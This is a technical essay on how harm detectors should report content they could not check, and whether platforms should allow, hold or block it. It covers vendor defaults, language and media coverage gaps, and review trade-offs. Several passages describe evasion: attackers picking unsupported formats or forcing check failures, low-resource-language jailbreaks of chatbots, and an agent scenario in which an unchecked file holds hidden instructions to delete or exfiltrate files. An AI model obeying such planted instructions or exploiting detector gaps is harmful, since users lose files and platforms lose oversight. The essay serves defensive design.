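      "version": "detector-3.1"
    },
    {
      "category": "hate",
      "parts": ["caption", "image"],
      "status": "not_checked",
      "reasons": ["image_not_supported"],
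      "score": null,
      "version": "detector-3.1"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each check has one category and a list of the parts that the detector assessed together. The detector checked the caption and image together for violence, so violence needs only one entry. Hate needs three, because the detector checked the caption but not the image or the combination of the two. Without an entry for the combination, a future detector that checked the caption and image separately would appear to have covered everything, even though a harmless caption and a harmless portrait can be insulting together.

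The status is a single word, as it is at VirusTotal. It can be "nothing_found", "not_checked", "flagged", "uncertain", "pending" or "not_applicable". Software that combines the results counts "not_applicable" as false, because the harm can't occur where the check doesn't apply.

The outcome follows Kleene's table but divides "unknown" into two values. It is "harm_found" if any check raised a flag. Otherwise, it is "incomplete" if a required check did not finish and "uncertain" if every check finished but at least one was inconclusive. It is "nothing_found" only if every applicable check finished and found nothing. The report always lists the unchecked pairs, so a moderator who overturns a flag for violence can see that the check for hate is still missing.

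The summary deliberately has no true/false `flagged` field, so developers have to decide what to do with each outcome. The safe test is whether the outcome equals "nothing_found". A program that only checks that the outcome isn't "harm_found" would still pass the seaside post.

The version shows which results are out of date. If version 4 of the detector can assess images for hate, the platform can find every image that version 3.1 left unchecked and resubmit it. This requires a name that identifies one particular model. The name in the war-film response, `omni-moderation-latest`, doesn't do that. Google's results include the exact version of the filters and its release date.

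A detector cannot report on content it never received. If the platform's own software drops the cartoon before sending the post, even an accurate detector will return "nothing_found" for the caption. The platform should therefore make its own list of every pair of category and part when the post arrives, mark each pair "not_checked", and change an entry only when a matching result comes back. The entry then stays "not_checked" if an attachment is lost or a response never arrives.

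### How client code turns null into false

A null score is safer than 0 because it is not a number, so averages can leave it out and a carefully written program will detect it. But many programming languages convert null into a value that looks safe. The table shows what happens in four common languages when a program reads a null score or flag.

| Language | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
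| Python | Tests `score >= 0.5` | The program stops with an error |
| Python | Combines the flags with `any(flags)` | Null counts as false |
| JavaScript | Tests `score >= 0.5` | False, because null becomes 0 |
| Go | Reads the flag into an ordinary true/false field | The field keeps its default, false |
| SQL | Tests `score >= 0.5` | Unknown |
| SQL | Replaces blanks with `COALESCE(score, 0)` | 0 |

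Python's error is inconvenient, but it reveals the missing score. The other conversions bring back the old problem without warning. For the beach photo, Python's `any` would combine six false values and seven nulls into false, where Kleene's table gives unknown. SQL, the standard language for databases, follows Kleene's table, so a post with a null score appears neither in a list of posts scoring at least 0.5 nor in a list of those scoring below it. An analyst who adds up the two lists may notice that some posts are missing. Some analysts may replace the nulls with zeros, which puts the unchecked posts in the list of those scoring below 0.5.

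Leaving a field out carries the same risk. For the 2023 version of Azure's response format, Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* requires each result to have a category but not a severity. If the severity were missing, a Go program that reads it into an ordinary number field would record 0, the value for no harm. The explicit "not_checked" in the specimen is not lost in these conversions because it is text that no common language turns into "nothing_found".

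Information about coverage can also be lost when one service passes results to another. Developers can use Model Armor through Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with language models, instead of calling it directly. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide by the AI-testing company Promptfoo, points out that Vertex's responses don't include the results for each filter. An unblocked answer therefore doesn't prove that the screening ran. Promptfoo advises developers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results. Libraries that simplify a detector's response, such as any-guardrail with its `valid` field, also need a third value for inputs that weren't checked.

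### Whether coverage reports help attackers

Removing coverage from a detector's response would hurt defenders more than attackers. A report that lists every gap could show an attacker where to send harmful content, but OpenAI, AWS and Google already publish many of their detectors' gaps, and attackers can infer others from the posts that get through. Without coverage information, a developer who receives a 0 can't tell whether the detector checked the input.

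The objection is stronger for gaps that are not public, such as a fault that began an hour ago. If senders could see that a check had just timed out, an attacker who was trying to cause that failure would know at once that it had worked. In its draft of XACML, OASIS acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder for an adversary to work out how to gain access, and it advises systems to name missing attributes only when this would not compromise security. But it also holds that the security of the system "should not depend on the secrecy of the policy".

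The detector can give the status to the developer's software without showing it to the person who sent the content. An attacker can still open a developer account and test the same detector. The provider can limit what such an account reveals by returning a broad reason, such as "failed", and keeping the technical details in its own logs. The developer can treat the content as unchecked without knowing which server broke.

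### What developers, moderators and users should see

Most developers want a yes or a no, but a detector with thirteen categories produces 26 results for a post with two parts. The developer of a small forum shouldn't have to write rules for all of them. The detector's software library can combine the results, so the developer only has to list the categories that matter and handle four outcomes. This is more work than handling one flag, but the extra cases exist even if the detector doesn't report them.

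Moderators could easily get too many warnings. The invented platform receives 50,000 posts a day, 15,000 of them images, so a detector that checks only text for hate would produce 15,000 incomplete results every day. A moderator's screen should show this permanent gap once, as "15,000 images not checked for hate", and reserve alerts for changes. If 40 checks usually fail each day and 900 fail today, someone should investigate, but nobody would notice the extra 860 if the software added them to the 15,000.

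On the page for a single post, the unchecked parts should look different from both harmful and cleared ones. Trend Micro's *Possible Reasons for Analysis Failure* describes a system for examining suspicious files that uses a grey icon to mark any file it has not analysed. The document also lists the possible reasons in a table, with an action for each. A harm detector could similarly put a grey mark next to the cartoon with the text "not checked for hate: images not supported". It should not put a green mark on the whole post, even if it has cleared the caption.

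People who use the platform need much less detail. A reader who saw "not checked for hate" beneath a holiday photo might suspect the photographer, although the label only describes what the detector did. Readers might also assume that every picture without the label had been verified. Showing them no label is better, as long as the platform does not advertise its posts as checked. If it does, it should name the kinds of harm and content that the claim covers.

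The platform should tell users whether it has published their post and, if it hasn't, explain why when they can do something about it. "This file is too large to check. Please send a smaller version" helps an honest user and reveals little that would help someone evade the detector, since the detector will check the smaller version. If the user can't fix the problem, "Your post is waiting for review" is enough, provided that someone will review it.

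## Whether to allow, hold or block what could not be checked

When a detector reports that it has not checked a picture for hate, the platform still has to decide whether to publish it. A fail-open system lets through content it could not check, while a fail-closed system holds or blocks it. A platform may need both, because the better choice depends on why the check is missing and how much harm a mistake would do.

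### The case for failing open

Most unchecked content is harmless. At the 2% prior rate, a platform that blocks unchecked posts stops 49 harmless ones for each harmful one. Real rates of harm can be much lower. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, blocking unchecked tweets would stop about 340 non-hateful ones for each hateful one.

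A fail-closed service also stops working whenever its detector does. Suppose the detector fails for ten minutes on the invented platform with 50,000 posts a day. About 350 posts arrive in that time, 7 of them harmful. If the platform publishes them all and checks them afterwards, a detector with 90% recall will catch about six of the seven harmful posts within minutes. If it refuses them all, it rejects about 340 harmless posts to prevent harm that would mostly have been brief.

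Even a working detector leaves harmful posts on a platform. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful tweets they studied were still online five months after being posted, so seven more harmful posts during an outage would hardly change what users see. This is a good argument for allowing unchecked posts during an outage, but it is weak when the detector never checks a format at all.

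Wrongful blocks are common enough to matter. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed to them since the Digital Services Act took effect. The error rate among all decisions is probably lower, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But those decisions usually rested on some judgment about the content, whereas a platform that blocks unchecked content has made none.

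### The case for failing closed

The figure of 49 harmless posts for each harmful one holds only if harmful posts go unchecked no more often than harmless ones. Under a fail-open rule, someone who can choose an unsupported format or make the check fail will do so to get around the detector, and the share of unchecked posts that are harmful will rise.

Some harms are also severe enough to justify blocking unchecked posts. If 2% of these posts are harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the expected harm from allowing one is equal to 20 wrongful blocks, compared with 0.98 for blocking it. The two are about equal if only one post in 1,000 is harmful. Deleting a post later doesn't help much if it revealed where someone is hiding from a violent partner.

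Failing closed also makes faults hard to ignore. If an expired password disconnects the detector, users of a fail-closed service will complain within minutes. A fail-open service will seem to work better than usual because it no longer flags harmless posts by mistake, so the fault may last for months.

Both arguments can hold for the same platform, because inputs go unchecked for different reasons. An outage is usually short and accidental, and the platform can run the check afterwards. Waiting does not make an unsupported format checkable, and attackers can plan to use one.

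### What Google, LiteLLM and Amazon chose

Developers who run Google's Gemini models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform can have Model Armor screen prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an error. Google acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

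In a region without Model Armor, every request goes unscreened, whereas outages cause this only occasionally. The integration also doesn't screen PDFs or other uploaded files, so developers have to send those to Model Armor themselves. Google is stricter about some configuration mistakes. If a developer's Model Armor template, which holds the filter settings, doesn't exist in the region, the request fails instead of going through unscreened.

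By default, LiteLLM's gateway blocks attachments it cannot scan, but developers can relax that rule in two ways. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, turning off `fail_on_error` lets content through whenever a check fails. The narrower setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, admits only attachments that arrive without any content to scan, such as web links. With this setting, LiteLLM still blocks the request if Model Armor fails or a document exceeds 4 MB, so a developer whose users often share links can allow them without letting other unchecked content through.

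LiteLLM's connection to Model Armor doesn't apply its strict default to images. It lets them all through unscanned, whatever the setting, even though by default it blocks a harmless 5 MB report.

LiteLLM also connects to Prisma AIRS, a security service from Palo Alto Networks. According to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, developers can choose whether to block or allow requests when this service is unavailable, and the default is to block. Under "allow", requests pass after a timeout, a network error, a server error or a rate limit, but an invalid key or security profile still blocks them. This makes sense because an outage usually ends by itself, while an invalid key would let requests through unchecked until someone noticed. Rate limits are less clearly accidental, because a single sender can cause them with heavy traffic. When LiteLLM allows an unchecked request, it adds a header containing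 the word "unscanned" to the response, so the developer's software can find the request and check it later.

Amazon's web firewall offers three options for a request that is too large to inspect in full. In AWS's example, a request is 9,000 bytes and the limit is 8,192, so "Continue" inspects the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the other 808. "Match" and "No match" skip inspection and treat the request as matching or not matching the rule. With "Match", a rule that blocks attacks will therefore block the uninspected request, but a rule that admits approved requests may let it through.

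Amazon's web console makes the operator choose one of the three. Outside the console, the default is "Continue", so an operator who never considered the question can admit content that the firewall did not inspect. AWS advises operators to write explicit rules for the large requests they need to admit and to block the rest, which makes each exception a deliberate decision that someone can review.

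### Between allowing and blocking

Platforms have several options besides publishing and refusing. Which to try first depends on why the check is missing.

| Reason | First response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The detector failed or timed out | Delay the post and retry | Too slow for live conversation |
| The file is too large | Split it or ask for a smaller version | Some files lose their use when smaller |
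| The detector doesn't take audio | Transcribe it | A transcript leaves out tone |
| The language is unsupported | Use a second detector | It may be unreliable too |
| No automatic check works | Review it or limit its audience | Reviewers are scarce |

A second detector helps most when its coverage differs from the first one's. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial detectors on the languages of Singapore. On one set of Tamil messages, OpenAI's moderation model had an F1 score of 7.4 out of 100, while Google's Model Armor scored 73.4. Amazon's guardrails did not support Tamil. A forum that relies on OpenAI could therefore send its Tamil posts to Google. The researchers' own detector scored 66.6 on this set, so the Tamil result does not favour it over Google's.

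Converting content to another format can remove evidence of harm. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that transcribing speech discards hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. A polite sentence spoken in a menacing voice would look harmless in the transcript.

Human review takes more work for unchecked content because reviewers don't know where to start. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best detectors ranked about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score. Out of 10,000 scored tweets, reviewers could find about half the hateful ones by reading the 320 with the highest scores. Without scores, they would have to read about 5,000 at random, or 16 times as many. Instead of reading unscored posts at random, they could start with those reaching the most people.

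Tonneau and colleagues also suggest reducing a post's visibility instead of removing it. Suppose a platform shows an unchecked image to 50 people instead of the usual 1,000. If harm is proportional to the audience, the expected loss from a miss falls from 2.00 to 0.10 under the invented figures used earlier. If losing the other 950 viewers is a quarter as bad for a harmless poster as being blocked, that adds about 0.25. The total of 0.35 is less than the 0.50 for a review. This calculation doesn't work for threats, because a threat can do its full harm with a single reader.

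A platform needs a deadline for deciding on content that is waiting to be checked, whatever it does with the content in the meantime. Holding content indefinitely has the same effect as blocking it, but the user may not realise that a decision has been made and so may never appeal.

### Who bears the cost of blocking

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are in an unsupported language, that 490 of those are harmless, and that a fail-closed platform blocks all 500. The 490 wrongly blocked posts are 5% of the harmless posts on the platform, but 100% of the harmless posts in that language.

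The same happens to people who depend on a particular format. Someone who can't type may use voice messages, and a deaf user may prefer to sign on video. A text detector can't check either, and speech transcription can't help with signing. Asking these users to send text instead may exclude them. The problem is milder for people with large files, who can often send a smaller one, but a scan that someone needs to magnify may be useless at low resolution.

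Language gaps are easier to measure. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke a set of rules. Starting with questions from experts in six African countries, the researchers used language models to write the rules and conversations in English, then machine-translated them into ten African languages. The table shows the models' F1 scores when the rules and the conversation were in the same language.

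| Guard model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| NemoGuard | 36.9 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight did worse in the African languages. Some of the drop may come from the translations, although the researchers discarded those with low quality scores. Error rates also differed widely between languages, at about 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, though the test had only 39 Nyanja conversations. A platform that treated African languages as one group would be too strict with Swahili or too lenient with Nyanja.

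Holding posts for review doesn't treat languages equally either. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which detectors rank tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. With the moderator numbers the company had reported, the system meaningfully reduced users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. A large reduction would have taken about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic. A rule that holds unchecked posts until a moderator is free could therefore delay German posts briefly and Arabic posts indefinitely.

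Some platforms may not know which users are affected. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight large platforms in the EU's new format. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Without that information, a platform can't tell which posts are in languages its detector supports.

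The evidence on chatbots is more encouraging. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test in which people got harmful answers from chatbots by asking in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Recent leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers in these languages at a rate within 1% of their rate in widely used languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

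These results concern the chatbots' own refusals and don't show that separate detectors have improved. But they weaken the case for blocking a Bengali message only because the detector can't process it, if the chatbot receiving it refuses harmful requests about as well in Bengali as in English. A social network has no such second safeguard, because its readers see whatever it publishes.

### Whether wider coverage is the real remedy

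Developers could avoid many of these choices by building detectors that can check every type of input. A platform whose detector can assess images for hate no longer has to choose between publishing them unchecked and blocking harmless ones. Such detectors have developed quickly. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes guard models for text, images, video and audio, and Zhu and colleagues followed with GuardReasoner-Omni, which covers the same media and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

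The table gives F1 scores for the larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni at detecting harmful requests. The averages give more weight to larger test sets.

| Medium | Average | Best test set | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| Images | 92.4 | 99.6 | 71.1 |
| Video | 81.2 | 95.9 | 57.9 |
| Audio | 86.0 | 100.0 | 45.4 |

Scores vary widely among the test sets behind each average. In audio, the model scored 100 on a set of harmful requests that combined speech and text, but only 45.4 on MuTox, a set of toxic speech in many languages. The second result would matter more to a platform for voice messages. The average for images comes mostly from two large sets that pair pictures with text, one of which also supplied training data. On the three sets of images without text, the weighted average is about 78.

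A detector can support video and still leave part of a video unchecked. During training, the model received one frame per second and at most 128 frames. If a developer kept those limits after training, the model would receive at most 128 of the 600 frames sampled from a ten-minute video, and would miss anything that appeared only between samples. An accurate report would list the video as partly examined. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their data mostly contain single media and pairs, such as video with text, whereas a video with speech and a caption combines three media.

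Developers also tend to extend coverage one area at a time. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, covers many languages but leaves chatbots' replies to a later version. LiteLLM began sending attached documents to Model Armor only in version 1.92.0, so anyone who wants to know whether an older document was safe needs a record of whether LiteLLM sent it for scanning. Each new file type or language starts outside some detector's coverage, and even a detector that covers them all can time out.

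Wider coverage therefore leaves fewer hard choices, though some remain. It can also make the gaps that are left easier to overlook, because developers who rarely see an unchecked result have less reason to write code to handle it.

### A decision table

The table below applies to content that is still unchecked after the platform has retried the check and tried any second detector or conversion it has. Severity is high if the expected harm from letting the content through outweighs the burden of reviewing it. With a 2% chance of harm and the invented figures used earlier, this is the case when a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a wrongful block. Harm is reversible if deleting the content or undoing an action later would remove most of the harm. A platform has enough reviewers if someone who understands the content can examine it in time.

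| Severity | Reversible? | Adversaries | Enough reviewers? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Few | Either | Allow it, and recheck when possible |
| Low | Yes | Many | Either | Limit its audience, and review what spreads |
| Low | No | Either | Either | Allow it, and audit a random sample |
| High | Either | Either | Yes | Hold it for review |
| High | Yes | Few | No | Limit its audience, and recheck when possible |
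| High | Yes | Many | No | Block it, and offer a form that the detector can check |
| High | No | Either | No | Block it, and offer a form that the detector can check |

The platform should apply the table separately to each category of harm, because one picture may be unchecked for both mild insults and credible threats. It also has to update the severity whenever an audit finds that the share of harmful content has changed.

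### A forum, a children's service and an agent

A public forum lets anyone register, so it should expect adversaries, but its moderators can delete posts. Suppose its detector can't assess images for hate. If the forum weighs a miss at 20 and the prior rate of hateful images is 2%, severity is low. The forum can then show new images to the poster's followers, keep them out of search results and recommendations, and have moderators look at any that spread. If a random audit shows that the share of hateful images exceeds the earlier threshold of 2.5%, severity becomes high, and the forum should hold new images for review, or block them if it has too few reviewers. When the detector has only timed out, delaying new images for a few minutes is simpler and treats everyone alike.

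On a children's service, the main danger may be a private message from an adult who is trying to gain a child's trust. That adult has a strong reason to evade the detector, and deleting the message later doesn't undo the contact. The service should hold unchecked messages from strangers if it has enough reviewers and block them if it doesn't. It can reduce the burden on honest users by offering voice messages only between contacts whom parents have approved, although an approved contact can also be an abuser.

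Failing closed can endanger a child too. If a child describes abuse in a voice message to the service's support team and the software can't transcribe it, the software must not hold the message. It should send the recording straight to trained staff, who can listen to it.

An AI agent that can act on files needs separate rules for reading and acting. Suppose a user asks it to tidy a folder that contains a document too long for the detector to check. The document may hold hidden instructions to delete other files or send them to a stranger. The agent could summarise the document, but the software around it should then prevent it from deleting or sending anything until the check is complete or the user approves the specific action. If the agent works on a copy of the folder, deletion moves to a more lenient row of the table because the user can undo it, but sending a private file to a stranger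 still can't be undone.

If the user is asleep and can't give approval, the agent can skip the unchecked document and continue with the rest. LiteLLM's connection to Model Armor supports this. If a check on a tool's result can't be completed, LiteLLM by default withholds the result and returns an error instead. Google's rule of continuing without the check would suit this agent poorly, because an outage would pass unscreened text to a model that can delete files.
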